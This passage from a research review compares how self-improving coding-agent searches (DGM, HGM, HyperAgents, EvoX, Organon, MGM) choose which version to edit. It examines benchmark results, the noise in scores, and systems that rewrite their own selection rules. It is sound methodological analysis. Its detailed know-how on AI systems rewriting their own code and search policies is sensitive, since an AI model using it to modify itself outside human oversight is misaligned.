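| Best calibration edit | 85.1 ± 3.7 | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 82.8 ± 2.5 | 24.2 ± 2.6 |
| Parent-score rule | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 4.5 | 84.2 ± 2.7 | 23.0 ± 2.9 |
| HGM-style selection | 86.5 ± 4.7 | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 85.1 ± 2.4 | 25.7 ± 2.9 |
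| Readout | 86.6 ± 2.8 | 65.2 ± 4.2 | 87.0 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 4.0 |

In the earlier contest, HGM led the DGM by 3.4 points on Polyglot, but HGM-style selection with Claude had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs on that benchmark. If two equally good methods both varied this much, one run of the first would beat one run of the second by at least 3.4 points about 27% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 21 runs of each method.

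#### HGM-style selection against the parent-score rule

HGM-style selection beat the parent-score rule in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points and by 2.1 on average. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that average is about 0.7, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods spent their budgets differently, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence so far that pooling beats greedy selection.

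The researchers gave every method the same number of checker evaluations, 9,280 per run on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+. The parent-score rule used 83% of this budget for calibration on Polyglot and 86% on HumanEval+, which left enough to make and test 24 children. HGM-style selection needed no calibration and made 144 children on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+, six or seven times as many.

The parent-score rule gained nothing from calibration. Its only input is the parent's score, and the fitted slope was positive. Any positive slope ranks the proposals in the same order, so the search could have skipped the fitting and chosen the parent with the highest score. The rule also could not return any of the 96 edits tested during calibration. The best of those averaged 63.2% across the four settings, the same as the agents the rule did return.

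A fair greedy baseline would use the whole budget to make 144 or 176 children of the top-scoring version. It might close the gap, or it might get stuck and waste the extra children. The experiment shows that HGM-style selection with many children beats a nearly greedy rule with few, but it does not separate the effect of the rule from that of the number of children.

#### How much came from building on earlier edits

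The same experiment gives a rough test of whether HGM-style selection gained anything from growing a tree. At the first step of the parent-score search, all eight proposals tie because they share one parent, so the rule takes the earliest. The edits chosen this way are in effect a random sample of single edits to the starting agent. Their average scores, in the order of the table, were 81.7% and 57.4% with Claude and 80.6% and 22.2% with GPT-4o, so an unselected edit barely changed the score on average.

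Individual edits differed in their effects. Their scores had standard deviations of 3.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 for repeated tests of the unchanged starting agent. Removing the test noise leaves a standard deviation of about 2.5 to 3 points in the edits' true effects.

Suppose a search made 144 or 176 independent edits to the starting agent, never edited the resulting agents, and kept the top scorer on the steering tasks. If the effects and the noise are roughly normal, the chosen agent would gain 3.6 to 4.9 points on held-out tasks, depending on the setting. HGM-style selection gained 3.7 to 6.6 points, averaging 4.6. It clearly exceeded the estimate only with Claude on Polyglot.

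The estimate uses spreads measured from only 12 runs each, so it could easily be off by a point or more. Even so, a search could get roughly most of HGM's gain here by trying many single edits and keeping the best. These small scaffolds may offer few chances for one edit to build on another, and a search over full coding agents could behave differently. A search that always edits the starting agent would be an easy and useful control for both.

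#### Scoring edits before testing them

Comparing the readout with the parent-score rule is much cleaner, because they differ only in whether the text of an edit affects the choice. Both have the same calibration budget, keep four versions and test 24 children. The readout did better in every setting, by 1.3 to 5.4 points. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it led by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). With Claude on the same benchmark, the interval included zero.

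The readout also matched or slightly beat HGM-style selection despite testing far fewer children, with leads of 0.1 to 2.7 points. The researchers report an interval for one of these comparisons, GPT-4o on HumanEval+, where the lead was 1.9 points (interval −0.9 to 4.7). Choosing carefully among edits to a few good versions may therefore be about as useful as choosing parents by their clades and testing far more children.

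Counting checker evaluations also leaves out the work of writing edits. Over 24 steps, the readout method collects 192 proposals and tests only one in eight. With the 96 calibration edits, the language model writes 288 edits, compared with 144 or 176 for HGM-style selection. Writing an edit to these tiny scaffolds takes little work compared with testing a child on 48 or 64 tasks, but if an agent spends an hour reading and changing its own repository, discarding seven of every eight edits could offset much of the work saved on tests.

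## Whether a version's score predicts what its descendants achieve

A greedy search treats the version with the best score as the best one to edit. There are two reasons to expect this to work. A child starts with almost all of its parent's code, so it should inherit most of its parent's ability. A better coding agent may also be better at editing itself, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption of the DGM. If neither reason holds, a greedy search can keep editing the wrong versions even if its scores are perfectly accurate.

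### Two dips in a winning lineage

The DGM's SWE-bench run provides evidence against the greedy assumption. Zhang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the agent that scored 50% and found two ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, that had scored lower than their parents. Given the same scores, a greedy search would have built on neither, because a version that scores below its parent can't be the top scorer.

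This shows that a greedy search would have missed one particular route to 50%, but not that the dips in score reflected real drops in ability. An edit that doesn't change an agent's ability will still lower its measured score almost half the time. A drop is even more likely when the parent was chosen for its high score, since that score was probably a little lucky. Staged testing adds another source of error, because a strong parent may have been tested on 200 tasks and its child on only 60.

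Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the DGM's public logs to estimate the noise in scores. In the latest-only run, the gap between a child's score and its parent's had a standard deviation of 3.3 points on the tasks that both had attempted. If none of those edits had any real effect, all of that variation is noise, and noise alone could explain a dip of 3.3 points, or about two tasks in 60.

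Even if an edit really lowers an agent's score, it may contribute nothing to a descendant's later success. If a second edit then produces a much better child, that edit might have worked just as well on the original agent. Showing that the weak version was a stepping stone would require applying the later edits without the earlier one and finding that they no longer helped.

A greedy search might also have reached the same improvements by another route, because the same ideas tend to recur. Early in the DGM's run, as He points out, failures on three tasks, from two software projects and two parents, all led to the same proposal, an editing tool that could alter selected lines of a file. A greedy search would probably have received that proposal too, but it might have implemented it badly. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same editing tool led to very different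 scores, and an archive makes it easier to try several.

They also single out version 24, the ancestor of a large share of the later improvements, but they present it as a key innovation, not as a weak version whose descendants did well. If it raised the score when it appeared, a greedy search would have built on it too. A prominent ancestor is also unsurprising in a tree like this one, because any rule that favours high scorers will concentrate its edits on a few successful families, and most later versions will share a recent ancestor.

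#### A search with no stepping stones

He simulated the DGM with edits that had no effect on average. Each edit raised or lowered the agent's true score at random, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points that shrank as the score approached 100%. The simulation used the DGM's rule for choosing parents and matched the real run's share of working children and test noise. In this model, a version's prospects depend only on its current true score, so no weak version has hidden potential.

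| Search | Real best score | Simulated best score, median | Range covering 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Archive, fixed modifying agent | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Latest-only | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The model reproduces all three results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's settings come from the same runs, and a model with stepping stones might fit equally well. But it shows that random edits plus selection are enough to explain the DGM's rise to 50% and the occasional dips on the way.

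The simulated SWE-bench scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. If they are roughly normally distributed, about one simulated DGM run in ten would finish at or below 39.7%, the score of the single real greedy run. The model may overestimate the role of luck, though, since the three final scores had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the DGM on Polyglot.

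### What a child inherits

The same logs allow a more direct test of the greedy assumption. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, He found that when one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored 6.5 points higher on average. A version's score is therefore a useful guide to how well its next child will score.

Some of the missing 3.5 points is luck that the parent could not pass on. To remove this effect, He measured each parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the effect of the edit on the other half. Parents that were 10 points better had edits that were 1.5 points worse, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. Good versions passed on most of their lead but showed no sign of making better edits.

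A child's score depends more on which edit its parent makes than on a small difference between parents. A typical edit in this run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Edits raised the score by 1.1 points on average, but the real spread of their effects was about 6.4 points. If two parents differ by five points and their edits both vary this much, the weaker parent's next child will beat the stronger parent's about 29% of the time. For any single edit, a greedy rule is therefore more likely to produce the better child, but its advantage is small when the leader is only slightly ahead.

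These figures come from 39 children in one run and cover only children that worked. Self-editing did affect how many children worked. When the DGM's agents edited themselves, the share of attempts on SWE-bench that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, by He's count. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%, apparently because it had more trouble editing code as that code became less like its own.

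When the starting agent did the editing, each 10-point increase in the parent's score cut the odds of a working child by about 60%. When agents edited themselves, the same increase raised the odds by about 30%, though this may be noise. Editing its own code therefore helps an agent, but it is less clear that high-scoring agents are much more reliable editors than average ones.

Editing skill is easier to isolate when two editors start from the same code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement, describes two such experiments. The first tested STOP, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and itself. Its self-improved version was better at improving programs when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The second, AIDE², compared an agent that a search had discovered with one that people had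 designed, using each as the improver in three runs. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

The main reason to edit high scorers is therefore that their descendants inherit their abilities. This justifies a greedy rule when only one edit remains. Over many edits, a version's score could still be a poor predictor of how well its descendants eventually perform.

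### Correlations with the best later score

The Huxley-Gödel Machine depends on this longer-term question, because it picks parents by their clades instead of their own scores. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by looking back over finished searches. For each version with descendants, they took the highest score that any descendant had reached:

target(a) = the largest S(d) / (S(d) + F(d)) among the descendants d of a

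S and F are a version's passes and failures. The target is a proxy for clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected score of the final agent a search would pick from the clade. Wang and colleagues leave out the version's own score because it would otherwise appear in both the prediction and the result.

They then measured how well the target correlated with the value each system uses to judge a parent, which was the version's own score for SICA and the DGM and the clade's pooled pass rate for HGM. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

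| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled clade rate (HGM) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A version's own score always correlated positively with the target, but it accounted for only 8 to 20% of the variation. The pooled rate predicted the target better in every column. On SWE-bench, its advantage was large with weighting and small without it. The reverse was true on Polyglot, which is hard to explain and suggests that the figures are not very stable.

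#### Removing the target's branch

A pooled rate normally includes the best descendant's own results, so using it to predict those results would be partly circular. Wang and colleagues avoid this by excluding the version's own tests and the whole branch that contains its best descendant, so the rate comes only from the other branches.

The earlier six-version example shows what is left after this step:

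| Version | Own score | Best descendant | Results left for the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | B, 60% | C and C1, 51% |
| B | 60% | B1, 40% | B2, 36% |
| C | 44% | C1, 58% | none |

For A, the test is whether the results of C and C1 predict that a different branch will reach 60%. The test is fair, though it probably makes the pooled rate look a little worse than it is, because the removed branch is often the strongest evidence that the clade is good.

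The adjustment also excludes some versions from HGM's correlation. C has only one child, so it has no pooled rate after the removal. HGM's correlation can include only versions with at least two tested branches, while those for SICA and the DGM can also include versions with one. In an HGM tree of 55 versions, at most 27 can have two or more children, and the actual number is probably much lower.

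#### What else could produce the correlations

Wang and colleagues seem to have calculated each correlation on a different tree. The weighted and unweighted figures for SICA are identical, as they would be if every version had taken the same number of tests. SICA does give every version the same number of tests, but the DGM and HGM do not. The comparison between predictors is therefore also a comparison between trees.

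These trees were few, one per system on each benchmark, and some were tiny. SICA's unfinished SWE-bench search tested only about six versions. At most five can have had descendants, so the correlation of 0.444 was calculated from no more than five points. With five points, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.95. Larger trees contain less information than their size suggests, because a parent, its child and its grandchild can all share the same best descendant.

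The starting agent also lowers the correlation between a version's own score and its target. Every other version descends from it, so its target is at least as high as any other version's, but its own score is usually among the lowest in a successful search. Other early ancestors of the winner also tend to have low scores and high targets. These versions lower the correlation even if editing the top scorer was the right choice at every step.

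Greedy search never edits low-scoring versions, so they have no descendants to analyze. SICA's tree therefore cannot show whether those versions would have had poor descendants. The tree only includes descendants of versions that had the top score at some point, and a narrow range of scores tends to produce a weak correlation.

Clade size could raise HGM's correlation, because a larger clade is more likely to contain a very lucky score. At HGM's average of 14 or 15 tests per version, a single score has a standard error of about 13 points. If all versions were equally good and had that many tests, the best of four would appear about 13 points too high and the best of 16 about 23 points too high, so luck alone would make the larger clade's best agent look 10 points better. HGM reduces this problem by testing promising versions more often, but the target has no minimum number of tests.

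HGM makes more edits in clades with high pooled rates, so those clades grow larger and get more chances at a high score. A high pooled rate would therefore partly cause the success it appears to predict. The DGM instead moves edits away from versions that already have children.

Pooling could also predict better simply because it averages out noise. It would have that advantage even in He's simulation, where no version has hidden potential.

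Wang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by calculating both predictors for the same versions in the same tree. Their study supports pooling as a way to use a limited number of tests, but it is much weaker evidence that high-scoring versions produce poor descendants.

### Four parents with three children each

*Beneath the Surface*, by a different team also led by a Wang, reports a controlled experiment that avoids the problem of unequal effort by giving every parent the same number of edits. The experiment used four pools of four parents, one pool for each combination of two benchmarks and two starting scaffolds. The benchmarks were a set of 97 banking customer-service tasks and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One scaffold was MiniSWE, whose source code the search could edit. The other was OpenAI's Codex, where the search could change only the prompts, settings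 and surrounding code.

The four parents in each pool were the final agents of four different searches. Each parent produced three children, which made 48 in total. The experiment then followed these steps:

1. Each parent attempted 50 training tasks once.
2. The same editing process, taken from a method called A-Evolve, analysed those attempts and wrote three separate edits.
3. Every parent and child attempted the held-out tasks eight times. There were 27 of these for banking and 20 for coding.
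4. A parent's gain was the average held-out score of its three children minus its own held-out score.

In all four pools, the "best" parent, defined as the one with the largest gain, was not the agent with the highest held-out score.

| Pool | Gain of the best parent | How often existing rules picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | −2.0 points | 17.5% |
| Banking, Codex | +19.6 points | 8.8% |
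| Coding, MiniSWE | +4.0 points | 59.5% |
| Coding, Codex | +1.5 points | 55.7% |

A random choice would pick the best parent 25% of the time. With both scaffolds, existing rules did worse than chance on banking and much better on coding. Wang and colleagues conclude that current scores do not consistently identify the agents with the most room to improve.

However, four pools is a small sample. Even if score and gain were unrelated, there would be about a 32% chance that the top scorer had the largest gain in none of them. Three children per parent is also a small sample when edits vary as much as they did in the DGM. A spread of 6.4 points between edits gives the average of three a standard error of 3.7 points, about as large as the best gain in the first coding pool.

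The gain of 19.6 points is much larger than any other in the study, where no full search raised the overall banking score by more than eight points. It might reflect an unusually good starting point, or the parent's measured score might have been too low, which would inflate the gain by the same amount.

#### How the existing rules found the best parent

The percentages in the last column are averages over three selection rules. HyperAgents and GEPA both pick parents at random with unequal chances, while A-Evolve always picks the highest scorer. The averages leave out the fourth search method because it always builds on its newest version, a rule that has no meaning in a pool of unrelated agents.

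A-Evolve's greedy rule picks a single parent from each pool, so it adds either 0 or about 33 percentage points to each average. It must have missed the best parent in both banking pools, where the averages are below 33%. It almost certainly found the best parent in both coding pools, because otherwise HyperAgents would have had to draw one of four fairly similar agents at least two-thirds of the time.

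In the coding pools where the greedy rule picked the best parent, that parent did not have the highest held-out score. The rule picked it because it used a different score, from a single attempt at 19 validation tasks, which has a standard error of about 10 points. Judging by the study's results for each set of tasks, the four parents in a pool differed by only about 5 to 10 points on the held-out tasks, so the rule was choosing largely by luck. A random choice would find the best parent in at least two of four pools about 26% of the time, so the contrast between banking and coding may also be due to luck.

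The pools also contain none of the weak versions that an archive keeps and a greedy search ignores, which are the hardest part of the comparison between the two. Every parent had won its own search. The same outside process wrote all the edits, so the experiment tests whether an agent is a good starting point, but not whether it edits itself well.

### The largest gain or the best child

A search returns one agent, and it doesn't matter how much that agent improved on its parent. If a parent scoring 70% has a child scoring 72%, and a parent scoring 60% has a child scoring 66%, the second child improved more, but the search should return the first.

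Judging versions by their gain, meaning how much their descendants improve on them, puts high scorers at a disadvantage. They have fewer failed tasks left to fix, and if a parent's score was inflated by luck, its gain will look smaller than it is. In *Beneath the Surface*, repeated runs of the same agent varied enough to give each held-out score an error of roughly two points. Both effects make the top scorer less likely to have the largest gain, even if it is the right version to edit.

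The first banking pool shows how much this can matter. On the held-out tasks, the top scorer was about four points ahead of each of the other three parents, if they scored as they did in the study's main comparison. Even the parent with the largest "gain" had children that averaged two points worse than itself, and so about six points worse than the top scorer. Editing the top scorer would have produced better children unless they lost more than six points on average, and keeping it unedited would have been better still.

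The second banking pool suggests the opposite. Its parents differed by about seven points, so a gain of 19.6 points puts the best parent's children at least 12 points above the top scorer. If that gain is right, editing the top scorer was a mistake unless its own children gained at least 12 points. So this one pool may contain a real case of a lower scorer being the better parent, but its reported gain is the least believable of any pool's.

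A better measure would use the best child instead of the average one. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the *Hyperagents* study has a similar measure, called improvement@k. A fixed editing agent generates new task agents, and the researchers pick the best one on validation tasks, then score it on separate test tasks so that a lucky validation score doesn't inflate the result. *Hyperagents* uses the measure to compare editors, but the same procedure could compare parents.

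Judging parents by their best child instead of their average child can change which parent ranks higher, because more variation among children raises the expected best score. Suppose one parent scores 50% and its children average 50% with a standard deviation of three points, while another scores 46% and its children average 46% with a standard deviation of seven. The first parent has the better average child, but the best of ten children is expected to score about 55% for the first parent and 57% for the second. Neither a version's score nor HGM's pooled rate measures this spread.

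The retry loop from the earlier example is an extreme case. Version R scores 36%, and each edit has a one-in-ten chance of adding the missing selector and raising the score to 55%. The average gain per edit is 1.9 points, which would be easy to miss in noisy results. But if R has ten children, there is a 65% chance that at least one scores 55%, well above the 40% version that a greedy search would keep editing.

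Such a test would be expensive for full coding agents. Making ten children from each of four DGM versions and testing them on 60 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $14,000 at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, roughly as much as all the testing in one of their searches. The test would also cover only one generation of descendants, so it would miss a weak version that needed two or three more edits before its score improved.

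## Systems that rewrite their own selection rule

In the DGM and HGM, people wrote the selection rule, and it stayed the same throughout each search. Some systems from 2026 can rewrite their rule during a search, often because progress has stalled. Their logs record which rules a language model chose for which problems and how the search went afterwards.

### Parent selection in HyperAgents

HyperAgents can edit most of its own code, but in the main experiments Zhang and colleagues did not let it edit the rule for selecting parents, partly for safety and partly to keep runs comparable. The paper's default rule combines the sigmoid from the system's documentation with the DGM's penalty on versions that already have working children. In the six-version example, this gives C1 a 44% chance of being the next parent and B a 16% chance, almost the same as in the DGM.

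In a separate experiment, the system started with a rule that picked parents at random, and it could rewrite that rule. Zhang and colleagues compared five such runs with five that kept the random rule and five that used the handcrafted default. The test score averages the results on paper review and robotics.

| Selection rule | Median test score | Worst to best run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.030 | – |
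| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Rewritten by the system | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences between the three rules is statistically significant, and the worst run used the handcrafted rule. The random rule did surprisingly well, achieving about four-fifths of the handcrafted rule's gain, while most latest-only searches on the same tasks had achieved very little. Having old versions to return to seems to have mattered more on these tasks than choosing carefully among them.

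Within the first few iterations of every run, the system replaced random selection with a variant of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule for bandit problems:

value = normalised score + c × √(ln(K + 1) / (k + 1))

Here k is the number of children a version has, K is the total number of children, and c sets how much the rule favours versions with few children. The version with the highest value becomes the parent. If the scores in the six-version example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule picks B when c is below about 0.15 and C1 otherwise. Like the DGM's formula, the rule doesn't take into account how well a version's children did.

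Later edits added random draws weighted by score, along with bonuses for diversity, recency and top performance. Several runs also tried to detect stagnation. One piece of code raised c by 40% whenever the variance of the scores fell below 0.01. For scores between 0 and 1, that threshold is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the code could raise c even when the search had not stalled.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten rules fell short because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings. The experiment's design may also have made good rules hard to keep. The newest version in the archive always chooses the next parent, using its own copy of the selection code. If it chooses a parent from an older branch, the child may inherit an older rule, which then chooses the next parent. A better rule also does not raise the score of the version that contains it, because that score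 depends only on paper review and robotics.

### Changing the rule when progress stalls

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for programs to solve optimisation problems. The system checks progress every ten iterations of a 100-iteration run. If the best score has barely risen, a language model writes a new search strategy, using the record of earlier strategies and a summary of the current programs. The strategy determines which parent program to edit and what type of edit to make.

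One task was to write a filter for noisy signals. EvoX used five strategies in turn:

| Choice of parent | Type of edit | Iterations | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unrestricted | 11 | +0.03 |
| Top scorers | Unrestricted | 10 | +0.01 |
| Spread across different objectives | Large redesigns | 19 | +0.12 |
| UCB, favouring rarely used parents | Large redesigns | 16 | +0.06 |
| Top scorers | Small refinements | 14 | +0.03 |

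The large gains began when the search switched from unrestricted edits to large redesigns, so the new choice of parents may not have caused them. This weakens the apparent case for exploring first and refining the leaders at the end.

Other tasks do not show the same pattern. In circle packing, random selection made nearly all the progress in the first 21 iterations, and 20 later iterations spent refining the top scorers gained nothing. Liu and colleagues also compared several fixed strategies on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The two strategies that kept refining the top candidates did better than MAP-Elites, which maintains a grid of diverse solutions.

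Liu and colleagues also ran a control that picked parents at random throughout. Across 14 tasks and two language models, EvoX had a better average than this control in 26 of 28 comparisons. But the control used only unrestricted edits, so its weaker results are not due to parent selection alone.

### Organon's revisions

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record changes to parent selection in much more detail. Organon is a single agent that searches for better programs and can rewrite its own search methods between batches of attempts. They ran it once on each of 21 tasks, including programming-contest problems and GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), with up to 100 attempts per task. It changed parent selection in 19 of the 21 runs.

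Organon starts by choosing parents in proportion to their scores. When scores are large and close together, this is almost the same as giving every program an equal chance. In AHC026, a contest problem about rearranging boxes, the starting program scored 9,259 and the final best program scored 9,489. Under the initial rule, the best program would have been only 2.5% more likely to become a parent than the starting program. Most runs therefore switched to a rule that favoured high scorers more strongly.

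On AHC027, a problem about planning a cleaning route, Organon first switched to a tournament, which draws three candidates at random and picks the best of them. As the population grew, the chance of picking the leader fell to about 27%. That figure fits a population of ten, where three draws with repeats allowed include the leader 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. Organon then weighted each candidate by 1/r², where r is its rank, which raised the leader's chance to about 58%.

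That turned out to be too greedy. Six of the next eight attempts modified the leader, and all six made it worse. Organon then began to penalise recently used parents. It looked back over four selections and, every time a candidate appeared among them, shrank that candidate's weight to 30% of its previous value. With ten candidates and no other adjustments, this cuts the leader's chance from 65% to 35% after one selection and to 14% after two. After that, the search escaped a plateau that had lasted 20 attempts.

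On LayerNorm, a GPU kernel task, Organon instead moved from favouring diversity to favouring the leader. After three candidates tied at 18.95 times the baseline speed, it gave candidates that differed in structure from the leader a bonus, multiplying their weight by up to 1.75. But the extra attempts went to related designs that weren't improving, even though the leader's lineage was still getting faster. Organon dropped the bonus and multiplied the leader's weight by 2.5. The run's best recorded speed was 19.35 times the baseline, 2% above the tie. That gain is smaller than the variation on another kernel task, where repeated measurements of the same program differed by about 5% in either direction.

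Sometimes a greedy rule failed because its information was out of date. In AHC025, six workers ran at once, and the rule sent each new attempt to the best parent that had no recorded children. Because no child had finished, five of seven attempts went to the same parent, and none improved on it. Organon then began counting unfinished children too. The same problem could arise in any search that runs several edits in parallel, including searches over agents.

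#### Giving parents credit for their children

On ConvDiv, another kernel task, Organon tried a rule somewhat like HGM's. The rule ranked each candidate by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. As a result, a parent only 1.13 times as fast as the baseline ranked ahead of a candidate that was 2.85 times as fast, and the rule produced the two worst results of its batch. Organon then cut the weight of children's results to 5%.

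The slow parent presumably owed its rank to one very good child, but the search could have edited that child directly. HGM's pooled rate would give the parent less credit for one good child. The episode suggests a risk in rewarding ancestors, but two bad results are too few to reject the idea.

### Towards the leader or away from it

Organon usually changed its rule to favour the leader more when the current rule barely favoured high scores, or when the leader was still improving and other candidates weren't. It changed the rule to favour the leader less when attempts to improve the leader kept failing or repeated the same idea.

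Organon made both kinds of change to its selection rule on AHC008, a problem about fencing in pets. At one point, the rule gave the best candidate about 90% of the total weight, and later six of eight attempts went to a group of nearly identical programs. The one attempt outside that group made the largest gain of the run, so Organon set aside a quarter of its selections for branches with untried ideas. It later added a way to choose parents from outside the top three. When the next breakthrough came from a child of the best candidate, Organon allowed this only when the best candidate had stalled.

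ConvDiv ended up with a similar rule. It concentrated on strong lineages but reopened the whole population after ten selections without a new best score. This fits the earlier calculation that an archive becomes more useful once the leader stops improving. HyperAgents also wrote code to explore more when progress slowed, and EvoX's designers built in a similar trigger. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language models writing these rules probably learned from much of the same research on search and bandits.

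The logs also contain some possible stepping stones. In AHC027, the final program's ancestry includes three candidates that scored worse than their parents. In LLM-SQL, a data-reordering task, the starting program still had the best result on one of five datasets long after Organon had dropped it from the population. Organon brought such programs back as parents, for much the same reason that a Pareto archive keeps specialists.

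AHC026 is a counterexample. Organon found that all its large gains from redesigns had come from programs of at most about 27 kilobytes, and it reserved 30% to 55% of selections for compact programs, but the final record came from refining the main line.

### What the logs cannot show without a control run

A system usually changes its selection rule after a bad stretch, and a bad stretch can end by chance. Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of setting a record under any rule. Then 20 attempts in a row would produce no record 36% of the time, and the next eight would include at least one 34% of the time. If the system changed its rule after the first 20, the log could easily make it look as if the change had produced the new record.

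Organon also changed many things at once. It made a median of 11 revisions per run, including changes to prompts, tools, memory and testing. In AHC027, the attempt that ended the plateau combined ideas from two programs, so the new selection rule may have helped only a little. Ahmed and colleagues therefore make no causal claims about individual revisions.

The comparison between Organon and EvoX doesn't isolate parent selection either. With the same language model and a limit of 100 attempts, Organon won all ten contest problems, averaging 2,479 points to EvoX's 2,056. But Organon could also repair broken programs and repeat noisy tests, neither of which counted as a new attempt.

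A better test would be to copy the search just before a revision, continue one copy with the old rule and the other with the new one, and repeat this several times. Organon already keeps its history when it changes a rule and can undo most changes, so this should be fairly easy to set up.

In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did run a control, though for whole searches instead of single revisions. Their system rewrites its exploration policy between rounds and tests each new policy by replaying recorded search trees, which requires no new attempts at the task. The policy decides which branches to continue, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop. The control started with the same policy and never changed it.

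On two GPU kernel tasks, the changing policy reached about the same speed as the control with 44% and 59% fewer attempts. On two others, it found kernels 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast as the control's in a similar number of attempts. In a search for a faster statistical solver, it used 317 agent calls instead of 550. Its solver had a better average running time but was slower on five of the six test datasets.

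These results support adapting the search as it runs, but not a particular way of choosing parents. Some of the savings came from making fewer attempts. On ConvDiv, the policy cut attempts per round from 110 to 50 while results were improving, then raised them again when results levelled off.

Replay also gives a policy no credit for continuing from stepping stones that the original search abandoned, because it can reveal only results that the search recorded. If the search abandoned a weak branch, for example, the record doesn't show what two more edits would have produced.

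### Searching over solutions instead of agents

Organon and EvoX mostly choose among solutions to a problem, while the DGM and HGM choose among agents that will edit themselves. In Organon, separate language-model workers write the changes, so trying weak parents is less risky, as it was with GEPA's prompts. A kernel can also approach a hardware limit, as the leading LayerNorm design did. This gives a search a reason to move on to other designs, but the same reason may not apply to a coding agent.

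Organon modifies itself, but it doesn't choose among a population of its own versions. Its revisions form a chain, much as they would under the latest-only rule, except that it can undo changes. It withdrew at least one earlier revision in 12 of the 21 runs.

Zheng and colleagues also used their system to search over agent scaffolds, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the backbone model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 72.5% to 80.9%. A separate coding agent wrote the edits, so the scaffolds were not editing themselves. The search also used the same tasks to choose the winning scaffold. Zheng and colleagues did not run a second search with a fixed policy, which they estimated would cost more than $100,000.

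## Whether the compute is better spent on better edits or repeated attempts

A search can improve without changing how it picks parents, either by showing the editing model more evidence of what went wrong or by writing several edits and combining their best ideas. The same compute could instead run an unimproved agent several times on every task. If these alternatives bring larger gains than a better selection rule, the choice between a greedy search and an archive matters less.

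### Showing the editor more than one failure

MGM, Liu and colleagues' system, samples parents the way HGM does but can show the editing model two runs instead of one. If the runs show one version on two different tasks, the model looks for a weakness they share. If they show two versions on the same task, the version that failed edits its own code, adapting the other's approach without copying its files.

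Liu and colleagues compared MGM with HGM using a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each search had 200 task evaluations and 24 expansions, or about eight tests per version. They also took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Pro | Polyglot agent on Multilingual |
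|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| MGM | 78.3% | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

The HGM and MGM searches took about the same time, at 93 and 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified and 44 and 40 hours on Polyglot. They also used a similar number of tokens per step.

On SWE-bench Verified, MGM leads by three tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. On Polyglot it leads by nine tasks out of 59, or about three standard errors if the two agents' results correlate at 0.5. MGM's agent also solved 93.3% of the full 225-task benchmark, so its score did not depend on an easy subset. If the SWE-bench Pro subset had 60 tasks, HGM's drop there is two tasks, too few to show that its agent got worse. MGM's gains of 10 and 13 points on the two new benchmarks are each about two standard errors.

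The ablations on Polyglot are harder to explain. MGM solved 47 tasks (79.7%) without the edits that compare two tasks, and 44 (74.6%) without the edits that compare two versions. The full system solved 55, and HGM solved 46. Neither new kind of edit did much on its own, yet together they added nine tasks. They may only work well in combination, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for few repeat searches and tested only one budget.

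MGM changes testing and parent choice as well as the evidence. It favors testing versions on tasks that some earlier version failed, which makes comparisons between branches more common. When it compares two versions, it may edit a different one from the one HGM's rule picked. The experiment therefore shows how much a search can gain while keeping HGM's basic method, but part of the gain may come from these two changes.

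### The same greedy rule with a better diagnosis

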